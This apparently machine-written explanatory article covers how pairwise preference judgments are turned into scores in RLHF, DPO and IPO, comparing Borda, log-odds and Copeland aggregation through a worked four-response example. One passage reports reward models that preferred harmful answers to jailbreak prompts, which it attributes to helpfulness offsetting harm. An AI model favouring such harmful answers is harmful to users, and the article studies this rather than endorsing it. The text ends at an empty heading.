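# How the aggregation of pairwise judgments changes what preference training aims at

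## Pairwise judgments and the policy they train

Developers use preference training late in building a language model, an AI system that writes text in reply to a prompt. The model has first learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Developers then collect judgments that one response is better than another, and adjust the model so that it writes more of what the judges favour. They use comparisons because nobody can write down exactly what a good answer is. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes preference data as a proxy for the loss function (the formula that training minimizes) that developers would use if they knew how to write it.

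Most training methods need one number per response, and there are several ways to derive these numbers from pairwise comparisons. Different methods can rank different responses as best, so choosing a method is partly choosing what the model should aim at, even when it looks like a technical detail. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) argues that when judges really disagree, fitting scores to their answers is both statistical estimation and a decision about how much each judge's preferences count, which is an old problem in voting theory.

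### Judges and preference probabilities

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes an influential early version of the procedure. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. The researchers split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine responses supplied 36 comparisons. Two contractors looking at the same pair agreed about 73% of the time.

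Paid workers still compare pairs of answers. Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the tasks it gives to crowd workers in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Chatbot users also supply judgments, since they sometimes see two answers side by side and pick one. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that users are the best experts on their own questions, but that nobody controls the quality of their clicks. Models increasingly judge other models too. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a large language model labels the pairs in place of people. The word "judge" here covers all of these, human or machine.

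The preference probability P(y beats y') is the chance that a judge picked at random from the pool prefers response y to response y' for a given prompt. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an average over people, counting 1 for everyone who prefers y and 0 for everyone else. If we ignore ties, P(y' beats y) is 1 − P(y beats y'). Developers never observe P directly and have to estimate it from individual votes, often only one or two per pair.

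This definition simplifies by treating each judge as having a settled opinion. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and picked the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but it shows that judges can change their minds. A preference probability of 0.7 is therefore not enough to tell whether three judges in ten firmly disagree with the rest or all ten lean the same way but waver.

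The probability also depends on whom the developer hires. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, studied a dataset in which two crowd workers and two domain experts judged each pair. On the 2,885 pairs where the crowd workers agreed with each other and the experts did too, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha treats that figure as a lower bound because unanimous pairs are the easy ones. Across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed with each other on about half of the pairs. All three model judges that Jha tested agreed with the crowd workers more often than with the experts.

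### From comparisons to one number per response

In reinforcement learning, the usual method for the final step, the model writes a response, receives a numerical score, and becomes more likely to write responses that score highly. A comparison does not supply such a score because it concerns two responses at once. The judges also have not seen the new responses the model writes during training, so the developer needs a rule that extends their verdicts to those responses.

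The standard bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which also underlies chess ratings. It assumes that every response has a fixed score r(y), and that

P(y beats y') = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y')))).

The log-odds of y beating y', log(P/(1 − P)), equal the difference of the two scores. This is a strong assumption. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) give a small example in *Preference learning made easy*. If x beats y with probability 0.6 and y beats z with probability 0.7, the model implies that x beats z with probability of about 0.778, because the odds multiply (1.5 times 2.33 is 3.5, and 3.5/4.5 is 0.778). Real judges may prefer x to z at a different rate.

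In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. They adjust it so that the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to its outputs, makes the recorded choices as likely as possible. Then they train the language model to earn high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *IRPM* (2026) notes that reward models of this type remain common. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* says the factors combined in the single number include helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, as well as the judges' culture and the interface they used.

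Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, observed that a reward function determines the best penalized policy, and that the reward can be recovered from that policy, up to a constant for each prompt. Only differences of rewards enter the Bradley–Terry formula, so the constant cancels, leaving a loss that trains the language model directly on the comparisons. The policy still gives each response an implicit score. Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy even when the judges do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, provided that the best-fitting rewards are finite and that RLHF uses exactly those rewards. The two methods therefore have the same training aim, though in practice they can behave quite differently.

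Some recent systems aggregate pairwise judgments explicitly, by averaging scores, though they could have used another rule. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on one of its models, a judge model compares responses in pairs and gives each a helpfulness score. Every response is in two pairs, and its basic reward is the average of its two scores. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) compares all pairs of responses to a prompt and aggregates the scores in the same way.

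### A general score

Azar and colleagues wrote down a formula that covers many of the options:

s(y) = the average, over opponents y' from μ, of Ψ(P(y beats y')).

Here μ is the opponent distribution, which sets how often each other response serves as the opponent. The choice of opponents matters a good deal, but μ can be held fixed while the rest varies. Ψ is the score transform, a non-decreasing function applied to each preference probability before averaging. Three choices of Ψ give the three scores being compared.

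| Score | Ψ(p) | What s(y) measures | Gain in Ψ when p rises from 0.90 to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean win probability (Borda score) | p | chance of beating a random opponent | 0.09 |
| Mean log-odds | log(p/(1 − p)) | average log-odds of winning | 2.40 |
| Copeland score | 1 above one half, 0 below | share of opponents beaten by majority | 0 |

Applying Ψ before averaging can change which response ranks highest, because Ψ sets how much one lopsided win counts against several narrow ones. A strictly increasing function applied after averaging could stretch the gaps between scores but could not reverse their order. Zhang and Ranganath reach a similar family by asking which ways of evaluating a model respect both the judges' preferences and how often each response occurs. They find that only averages of this form do. Their proof requires Ψ to be strictly increasing, which rules out the step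 function behind the Copeland score.

If Ψ is the log-odds transform and the Bradley–Terry model holds, Ψ(P(y beats y')) equals r(y) − r(y'), and averaging over opponents leaves r(y) minus a constant. RLHF and DPO therefore maximize the mean log-odds. If the model fails, this no longer follows, and the fitted rewards rank responses by mean win probability instead. Halpern and colleagues trace this result back through several rediscoveries.

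### The policy that a score produces

A policy π assigns a probability π(y) to each response to a given prompt. The reference policy π_ref is the model before preference training. Training seeks the policy that maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(y)·s(y) − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. The KL weight β sets the price of moving.

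The solution takes a few lines, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has a compact version. The probabilities must sum to one, so add a multiplier λ for that constraint, differentiate with respect to π(y), and set the result to zero:

s(y) − β·(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Everything except s(y) and the log ratio is the same for all responses. Solving for π(y) therefore gives

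π(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(s(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y)·exp(s(y)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. To see that this is the maximum and the only one, call the solution π\* and substitute s(y) = β·log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z into the objective. It becomes

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π\*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it vanishes only when π equals π\*.

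So preference training, at its optimum, keeps the old model and reweights it. For any two responses,

π(y)/π(y') = π_ref(y)/π_ref(y') · exp((s(y) − s(y'))/β).

A response that the old model would never write stays at probability zero whatever its score, and a high-scoring response that the old model rarely wrote may stay rare. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the trained policy. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so comparing two sets of scores at the same β means little if they are on different scales.

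Training thus uses the spacing of the scores as well as their order, so two transforms that rank every response the same way can still train noticeably different models. Suppose the old model writes three responses equally often, and β is 0.2. With scores of 1, 0.9 and 0, the trained policy gives them probabilities of 0.62, 0.38 and 0.004. With scores of 1, 0.1 and 0, the order is the same, but the first response gets 0.98 and the second about 0.01. The spacing stops mattering only in the limit as β shrinks to zero, where all the probability goes to the top-scoring response among those the old model could write.

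### The four-response example

A fixed table of preference probabilities makes the differences easy to follow. The table compares four responses, A, B, C and D, to the same prompt. Each entry is the probability that the row's response beats the column's.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.40 | – | 0.99 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.01 | – |

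The opponents of each response are the other three, with equal weight, and the old model writes all four equally often.

Nothing about these numbers requires confused or careless judges. Suppose that 55% of the pool put A first and the other 45% put A last. A might be a blunt answer, say, or a joke that some people cannot stand. The two camps have the same views about B, C and D, in these proportions:

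| Order of B, C and D | Share within each camp | Judges with A first | Judges with A last |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, D | 59% | 32.45% | 26.55% |
| C, B, D | 30% | 16.5% | 13.5% |
| C, D, B | 10% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| B, D, C | 1% | 0.55% | 0.45% |

A wins 55% of comparisons with each rival, because everyone in the first camp prefers it and no one else does. B comes before C in the first and last orders, which gives 59% + 1% = 60%. B comes before D in every order except C, D, B, which gives 90%. C comes before D in every order except the last, which gives 99%.

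Every judge here has a complete ranking and would never contradict it, so all of the disagreement is between judges. A is divisive because every judge ranks it either first or last, while almost all of them agree that D is worse than C. The pairwise table shows that A wins each contest narrowly, but it doesn't show that the disagreement over A is between judges. A pool of identical judges who each changed their minds about A from day to day would produce the same row for A.

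The table does not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Given B over C at 0.60 and C over D at 0.99, the model would put B over D at 0.993, but the table has 0.90. The table contains no cycle, because A has a majority over every other action, B over C and D, and C over D. Azar and colleagues used a four-action table that does contain a cycle, among three of its actions. They reported that DPO picked an action that beats one rival with probability 0.99 and loses to the other two, while the identity transform picked an action that beats every rival with probability 0.75. Yet averaging log-odds over their table also puts the action that beats every rival ahead, by 1.10 to 0.80, so the transform alone cannot explain why the two methods picked different actions.

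In the four-response example, mean win probability, mean log-odds and the Copeland score each rank a different response first. The judges, votes and opponents are the same for all three, so the difference comes from the transform applied to the win probabilities.

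## Averaging win probabilities

The identity transform leaves each preference probability as it is. The score of a response is then its plain average chance of beating the others:

s(i) = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ P_ij, summed over the n − 1 responses j other than i,

where P_ij is short for P(i beats j). In the four-response example, A has 0.55 against every opponent and so scores 0.55. B scores (0.45 + 0.60 + 0.90)/3 = 0.65, C scores (0.45 + 0.40 + 0.99)/3 = 0.613, and D scores (0.45 + 0.10 + 0.01)/3 = 0.187. B comes first, even though 55% of the judges prefer A to it.

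Voting theorists call this score the Borda count. A candidate at rank r on a voter's list of n gets n − r points. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), a paper on the manipulation of AI model rankings, describes this as one point for each candidate the voter ranks lower. Candidate i's average over all voters is therefore the sum, over every rival j, of P_ij, the share of voters who rank i above j. B averages 0.45 + 0.60 + 0.90 = 1.95 points out of a possible 3, and dividing by 3 gives 0.65 again.

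Pairwise comparisons are enough to compute this score because the points are evenly spaced. The harmonic version that *Leaderboard Hacking* also describes gives 1/r points at rank r, so computing it requires each voter's complete ranking. For the rankings behind the four-response example, it would put A first, with 0.66 points against 0.59 for B and 0.53 for C, because a first place is worth twice as much as a second.

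### Why a fitted reward model ranks by Borda score

Under fairly simple conditions, developers who fit a Bradley–Terry reward model are running a Borda count, usually without intending to, whether or not the model accurately describes their judges. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning* for "hidden context", their term for anything that affects the judges' answers but is not given to the reward model. Examples include a judge's identity, a judge's passing mood, or an instruction that only some of the judges received.

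Suppose the developer compares every pair equally often, has so many votes that the observed frequencies equal the true P_ij, and can give each response any reward r_i whatsoever. The fit minimizes

L(r) = −Σ P_ij · log σ(r_i − r_j), summed over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j,

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) turns a difference in reward into a predicted win probability. For each opponent j, response i appears in two terms, once as the winner and once as the loser. The derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), which equals σ(−t), so the two terms together contribute

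−P_ij · (1 − σ(r_i − r_j)) + P_ji · σ(r_i − r_j) = σ(r_i − r_j) − P_ij

to the derivative of L with respect to r_i. The simplification uses P_ji = 1 − P_ij. At the minimum the derivative is zero, and therefore, for every response i,

Σ σ(r_i − r_j) = Σ P_ij, summed over j ≠ i.

The fitted model may get individual pairs wrong, but it predicts the right total number of wins for each response, which is n − 1 times the response's Borda score.

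The left side puts the responses in the same order as their rewards. To see why, we can add σ(r_i − r_i) = 1/2 to both sides. The left side becomes f(r_i), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r_j) over all n responses and is the same function for every i. Each term of f increases with t, so r_i is greater than r_k exactly when f(r_i) is greater than f(r_k), which happens exactly when i has the higher Borda score.

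This argument assumes that the best rewards are finite. If one response wins every vote, no finite reward is high enough for it. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a penalty, (λ/2)·Σ r_i², to the loss. This adds λ·r_i to the left side of the condition, which also increases with r_i, so the order stays the same. The argument also requires σ to be strictly increasing. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) replaces σ with a curve that is estimated from the data and can have flat stretches, so two responses with different rewards can have the same total of predicted wins. The paper recommends ranking by the totals.

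The equation between predicted and actual wins is much older than language models. Halpern and colleagues find it in a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. He assumed that the Bradley–Terry model was true, as did several people who later rediscovered the equation. Halpern and colleagues say the statement closest to their own is in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, by Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009). Siththaranjan and colleagues name a different precursor, Rajkumar and Agarwal's *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data*, which showed that a Borda count and a Bradley–Terry fit both converge to an optimal ranking under a condition weaker than the model itself.

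In a recent restatement of the result, Halpern and colleagues assume that comparisons are unlimited, that the reward for each response can be set independently, and that both responses in every pair are drawn from the same distribution. The result may fail if developers compare some pairs far more often than others, which is a problem of how opponents are chosen. An and Du (2026) stress in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that designers can end up with a Borda count even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

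The free reward is probably the least realistic condition. A real reward model is one network with shared parameters, so raising the reward of one response moves the rewards of others. Halpern and colleagues report that this can break even the mildest guarantee, that a response every judge prefers to another gets the higher reward. This always holds with free rewards, but the preferred response can get the lower reward when rewards have to be a linear function of fixed features. For an actual reward model, the theorem therefore describes what the training loss pushes towards, which the network may not reach.

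In a small artificial test by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the fitted rewards closely followed the Borda scores and departed from the average values. The options were the numbers from 0 to 1, and there were two equally common types of judge. Both types valued each option a below 0.8 at a. From 0.8 upwards, one type valued it at 2a and the other at zero. The average value was therefore highest at option 1, while the Borda score peaked at about 0.9 for options just below 0.8. Option 1 had a Borda score of only 0.55, because half the judges put it at the bottom.

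### The fit and the policy in the example

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the four-response example, with A's reward fixed at 0, gives about 0.33 for B, 0.21 for C and −1.30 for D. The order is the Borda order, but the individual predictions are poor:

| Contest | Share of judges | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| A over C | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| A over D | 0.55 | 0.79 |
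| B over C | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| B over D | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| C over D | 0.99 | 0.82 |

A's fitted win probabilities are 0.417, 0.448 and 0.785 before rounding. They add up to 1.65, exactly the total in the judges' votes, although each is off by at least ten percentage points. The fitted model wrongly predicts that the judges prefer both B and C to A, and nobody could detect this error from the rewards alone.

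If the developer uses the mean win probability itself as the reward, with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the formula for the optimal policy gives B about 48%, C 33%, A 18% and D under 1%. The fitted rewards at the same β give B 75%, C 22% and A 3%. With β raised to 0.4, they give B 46%, C 34%, A 20% and D 1%, which is close to the first policy. The theorem determines the order of the fitted rewards but not the gaps between them, and here those gaps differ from the gaps in mean win probability mostly by a constant factor.

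### Identity preference optimization

Azar and colleagues designed a method that aims at the mean win probability directly, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. They call it identity preference optimization, or IPO, after the identity transform. It starts from the formula for the optimal policy. Write

h(y, y') = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y')/π_ref(y'))

for how much more the policy has raised y than y', relative to the reference. At the optimum, h(y, y') equals (s(y) − s(y'))/β for every pair. One could therefore train the policy by minimizing the average of

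(h(y, y') − (s(y) − s(y'))/β)²

over pairs drawn from μ. The loss is zero only when every gap is right. It is also quadratic in the log-probabilities, so it has no false minima. The solution is unique as long as the compared responses are the same ones that the reference policy can write. If the developer never compares some response, the loss settles the ratios among the others and leaves the probability of that one open.

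The obstacle is that nobody knows s(y). To estimate it for one response, a developer would have to collect votes against many opponents, and most datasets have only a vote or two per pair. Azar and colleagues show that a single vote can stand in for the difference of scores. Let I be 1 if the judge picked y and 0 if the judge picked y'. The average of

(h(y, y') − I/β)²

differs from the loss above only by a constant that doesn't involve the policy.

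This is a little surprising, since the expected value of I for a given pair is P(y beats y'), which is generally not s(y) − s(y'). It works because h is a difference between one term for y and one term for y'. When we expand the square, the votes matter only through the product of h and I. The term for y doesn't depend on the opponent, so averaging over opponents and judges multiplies it by the average of I, which is s(y). The same averaging multiplies the term for y' by 1 − s(y'). Only each response's average win probability remains, so one vote on each of many pairs works as well as many votes on each pair, provided the pairs cover the opponents properly.

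Every vote enters the loss twice, as a win for one response and a loss for the other, and the two squares combine into

(h(winner, loser) − 1/(2β))²,

again up to a constant. With β = 0.1, each vote pulls the log ratio towards 5. Opposing votes pull in opposite directions and partly cancel. Even when there is nothing to cancel, the target stays finite. Azar and colleagues take two responses of which one always wins, starting from equal probabilities. IPO gives the winner σ(0.5/β), which is 62% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1. DPO would give it 100% at any β, a weakness that comes from averaging log-odds.

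In their set-up, both responses are drawn independently from μ, so a response is sometimes compared with itself, with a win probability of one half. This shrinks the gaps between average win probabilities in the four-response example by a quarter. IPO at β = 0.1 then gives B 44%, C 34%, A 21% and D 1%, and lowering β to 0.075 recovers the earlier policy exactly. With thousands of possible responses, the correction is negligible.

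Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four actions. In one, the data were three votes, one per pair, that ranked the actions consistently. With strong regularization, IPO stayed near the uniform reference policy. At β = 1, its solution gives the three actions probabilities of about 45%, 32% and 23%, which is cautious, given only three votes. They left experiments on language models to later work.

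### Win rate as the measure of preference learning

Zhang and Ranganath argue that all of preference learning should be understood through win rate, the chance that a response from the trained model beats one from a chosen comparison model. When the comparison model samples its responses from μ, the win rate is the average of s(y) over the trained model's responses.

The argument builds on the earlier result that only averages of a strictly increasing function of P respect both the judges' preferences and how often each response occurs. The second requirement means, for example, that if a model writes like one model 30% of the time and like another 70% of the time, its measure should be 30% of the first model's plus 70% of the second's. A popular alternative, the share of recorded pairs that a model ranks correctly, does not meet both requirements because the model might almost never write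 the responses in those pairs.

Mean log-odds also satisfies both requirements, so the argument doesn't single out mean win probability, and Zhang and Ranganath treat the choice of function as open. Their conclusion is narrower than the slogan, but it is still useful because it distinguishes methods that optimize a win rate from those that only share its optimum.

DPO and IPO are in the latter group. They learn from a fixed set of pairs, so the win rate can fall even while the loss falls. This can happen, for instance, if the model gets better at ranking two responses in the set while shifting probability towards bad responses outside it. Zhang and Ranganath therefore advise developers to use win rate, not loss, to decide when to stop such training.

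Supervised fine-tuning on the winning responses, which trains the model to imitate whatever the judges picked, can't raise the win rate as far. Its win rate over the old model is at most 0.5 plus twice the variance of the mean win probability across the old model's responses. In the four-response example, counting self-comparisons as ties, this bound is 53.8%, whereas always writing B would give a win rate of 61.3%.

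By this theory, RLHF should do best and fine-tuning worst. Zhang and Ranganath tested it with Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, on two public datasets (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and OpenAssistant). A judge model relabelled all the pairs and later graded the results, so the true preferences were known. Fine-tuning performed as predicted, but RLHF did much worse than predicted.

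Zhang and Ranganath then varied the transform, the KL weight and the way of estimating preferences, and no transform was consistently best. With a Bradley–Terry reward model and β = 0.1, the identity transform and log-odds had similar win rates on the Anthropic data, 69.9% and 69.4%. On OpenAssistant, log-odds did better, with 66.7% against 54.3%. Replacing the estimated preferences with the grading judge's own should have helped every variant, but on the Anthropic data it left the identity transform at 68.4% and lowered log-odds to 50.3%. Whatever the objective, the best predictor of the final win rate was how low the training loss got. They conclude that optimization difficulties matter more in practice than the choice of target.

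That is a warning for anyone comparing transforms by experiment, but the test was a weak test of the transforms themselves. Where the Bradley–Terry model holds, every strictly increasing transform has the same best response, and Zhang and Ranganath say that OpenAssistant fits the model because its judgments come from global rankings. To distinguish the transforms, an experiment would need prompts where their best responses differ, like the four-response example, and training that reliably gets close to its target.

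### When the majority's favourite loses

In the example, A beats every other response by majority and 55% of the judges rank it first, but it comes third. This is the standard objection to the Borda count. A response can lose even with a much larger majority. Suppose a share q of the judges put X first and the rest put it last, while everyone puts Y directly below X or, if X is last, at the top. X scores q and Y scores (n − 1 − q)/(n − 1), so Y scores higher whenever q is below (n − 1)/n. With ten responses, X can be the first choice of 89% of the judges and still lose.

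A response that wins every contest by majority can't come last, because its score is above one half and the scores average one half. Likewise, a response that loses every contest by majority can't come first.

Defenders of the rule say that A ought to lose. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring breadth of acceptability. It selects a response that does reasonably well against every alternative over one with a narrow majority behind it, and it takes the size of each majority into account. B loses to A by ten percentage points but beats D by eighty, whereas A beats D by only ten. Critics answer that this favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Pairwise probabilities don't distinguish a response that divides the judges from one that the judges merely waver about, though both sides assume that the score does. A's narrow wins lower its score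 in either case.

The economist Eric Maskin gives a more ambitious defence of the Borda count in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem relies on a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which society's ranking of two options may depend only on how each voter ranks those two. Maskin argues that this is too strict because it prevents a voting rule from taking into account how strongly people feel. Under his weaker condition, the number of options that a voter places between the two may also count. The Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this condition along with several other axioms that nearly all voting rules satisfy. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) examines what other rules become possible when the conditions are relaxed.

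In the example, the 55% who prefer A to B rank A 1.5 places above B on average, and the 45% who prefer B rank it 2.5 places above A. B wins because 0.45 × 2.5 is more than 0.55 × 1.5. This is sensible if places measure strength of feeling, but the number of places also depends on what else is on the list. Without D, A wins with 0.55 to B's 0.525. The winner therefore depends on whether D is listed, even though the trained policy almost never writes D. It is hard to believe that removing D changed anyone's feelings about A and B.

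With only two responses, no others can rank between them, so the Borda count is a simple majority vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example of the harm this can do. A company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns not to mention the grant, which slightly benefits most users but greatly harms the students who need it.

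Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that, in general, a response's Borda score is the average, over judges, of the percentile at which each judge ranks it among all the options. A judge's top choice therefore counts the same whether it is life-changing or only slightly better than the rest. They don't regard this as purely a fault, since a rule that followed the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, so replacing Borda with another rule for pairwise data would not solve the problem.

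A broadly acceptable response can also be unsafe. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's dataset, in which some judges chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness judgments preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness judgments and 25.1% for the model trained on both. The researchers attribute the combined model's failures to Borda aggregation, which lets great helpfulness make up for harm. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because most ways of combining the two sets of judgments into one number would let helpfulness offset some harm. A variant that estimated a range of scores for each response and ranked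 responses by the low end reduced the rate to 13.4%.

Judges can also gain by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If A's supporters in the four-response example all claimed to prefer D to both B and C, D's score would rise to 0.533, B's would fall to 0.485 and C's to 0.432, and A would win with an unchanged 0.55. The supporters would have to act together and know roughly how everyone else votes, which would be hard for paid workers who see one pair at a time. It seems more plausible among organized users of a public chatbot.

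## Averaging log-odds

With the log-odds transform, a response's score is the average natural logarithm of its odds of winning:

s(i) = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ log(P_ij/(1 − P_ij)), summed over j ≠ i.

A win probability of one half has log-odds of zero, and swapping the two responses only changes the sign. Around one half the transform is nearly a straight line, so narrow majorities count much as they do in a Borda count. It gets steeper towards the ends, where one percentage point can add more than ten do in the middle. Raising a win probability from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70.

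The four-response example has these log-odds:

| | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | −0.20 | – | 0.41 | 2.20 | 0.80 |
| C | −0.20 | −0.41 | – | 4.60 | 1.33 |
| D | −0.20 | −2.20 | −4.60 | – | −2.33 |

C comes first, although most judges prefer A to it and most prefer B to it. Its 0.99 win rate against D, the worst response, contributes 4.60, which outweighs both defeats. B also beats D easily, but its 0.90 contributes less than half as much. C stays first only if its win rate against D is above about 95.3%, so B would come first if four more judges in a hundred preferred D.

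With β = 1 and an old model that writes all four equally often, the trained policy writes C about 52% of the time, B 30%, A 17% and D 1%. At β = 0.1, the value used earlier for mean win probability, C would get over 99%. Much of this concentration on C comes from the difference in scale. The mean log-odds span 3.66 and the mean win probabilities only 0.46, so a penalty with the same β is far weaker relative to the log-odds.

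The comparison that decides the outcome, C against D, is also the hardest to measure. With 100 votes on a pair, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is about 0.2 when the true probability is 0.5, but about 1.0 when it is 0.99, as it is for C over D. There is a 37% chance that all 100 judges pick C, which would make C's score infinite.

### When mean log-odds equals the reward

The usual justification for this score is the Bradley–Terry model. When the model holds, mean log-odds equals the reward minus a constant, so, as Azar and colleagues prove, maximizing it leads to the same policy as RLHF and DPO. (When a response never faces itself, as in the four-response example, all the gaps are larger by a factor of n/(n − 1), but the order is the same.)

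Under the model, the log-odds of preferring A to C equal the log-odds of preferring A to B plus those of preferring B to C, so a gap of 1 means the same thing anywhere on the log-odds scale, unlike a gap in win probability.

Averaging log-odds also makes the choice of opponents irrelevant. Suppose two responses have scores of 3 and 2. Against an opponent with a score of 0, they win 95% and 88% of the time, a difference of 7 percentage points. Against an opponent with a score of 2.5, they win 62% and 38% of the time, a difference of 24 points. Their log-odds differ by exactly 1 in both cases. At a given β, then, a developer who averages win probabilities trains a different policy for each set of opponents, even if the judges fit the model perfectly, while one who averages log-odds trains the same policy. This is probably the best argument for the transform, but it holds only if the model is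 true. In the four-response example, where the model fails, removing D changes the scores to 0.20 for A, 0.10 for B and −0.30 for C, so C drops from first place to last.

Developers can sometimes make the model true by design. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that it holds whenever the winning and losing responses come independently from two separate distributions. The score of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the "winning" distribution and its probability under the "losing" one. A developer who uses one model to write good answers and another to write bad ones meets this condition, but the resulting score describes the two generators and doesn't measure what a pool of judges would prefer. When votes come from real judges, the condition may well fail.

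When the model fails, RLHF no longer maximizes mean log-odds, because the fitted reward follows the Borda order. In the four-response example, B has the highest fitted reward, but C has the highest mean log-odds. With β = 1, RLHF on the fitted rewards gives B 36%, C 32%, A 26% and D 7%, and DPO has the same optimum. RLHF would therefore favour B over C even with unlimited votes and perfect optimization. A developer who wanted to maximize mean log-odds would have to estimate the log-odds of each pair and average them.

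The equality may not hold for a real network, even if the judges fit the model perfectly. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) studies policies whose parameters can produce only some reward functions. If the judges' true reward is not among them, DPO can't recover it.

### A least-squares fit

Mean log-odds has another derivation that doesn't require the model to be true. Write ℓ_ij for the log-odds of i beating j, and look for scores whose differences come as close as possible to all of them:

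minimize Σ (ℓ_ij − (r_i − r_j))², summed over all pairs.

Setting the derivative with respect to r_i to zero gives

Σ ℓ_ij = Σ (r_i − r_j) = n·r_i − Σ r_k,

where the first two sums run over the opponents j of i, and the last runs over all n responses. Only differences matter, so we can require the scores to sum to zero. Then r_i is the sum of i's log-odds divided by n, which is (n − 1)/n times its mean log-odds. The best-fitting scores and the mean log-odds are the same up to a constant factor.

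This derivation comes from psychology. In the 1920s Louis Thurstone modelled the sensations that two stimuli produce as draws from normal distributions, with the stronger sensation winning. His model uses the inverse of the normal distribution function instead of log-odds. Mosteller (1951), in *Remarks on the method of paired comparisons*, showed that the averaging procedure psychologists already used was the least-squares solution. Tsukida and Gupta (2011), in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*, explain how to use log-odds in the same fit. The two scales usually give very similar results, although log-odds stretch extreme probabilities a little more. C also comes first on Thurstone's scale, with 0.65 to B's 0.47, so its win does not depend on using log-odds.

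A Bradley–Terry reward model fits score differences to the same table but ranks B first. The last two columns below are centred to sum to zero.

| | Mean log-odds | Least-squares score | Bradley–Terry reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| C | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| D | −2.33 | −1.75 | −1.11 |

The fits disagree because their losses penalize errors differently. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry loss is, apart from a constant, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the judges' true probabilities and the fitted ones, with each pair weighted by how often the developer compares it. For a pair with true probability P, a small error δ in the log-odds produces a divergence of about P(1 − P)·δ²/2. The Bradley–Terry loss therefore penalizes the same error about 25 times as much at P = 0.5 as at P = 0.99, whereas least squares penalizes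 it equally at both.

As a result, the Bradley–Terry fit leaves a large error on C against D, predicting 0.82 where the true value is 0.99. Least squares gets closer, with 0.94, but fitting that pair more closely makes it reverse B and C. It predicts that 60% of judges prefer C to B, when 60% prefer B to C.

Mosteller had doubts about fitting transformed values and thought it might be more reasonable to choose scores that reproduce the original proportions. He tried this, but the results barely changed, as one would expect when the model fits well. Here the model fits badly, and the choice of error measure determines which response ranks first.

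### The part that scores cannot explain

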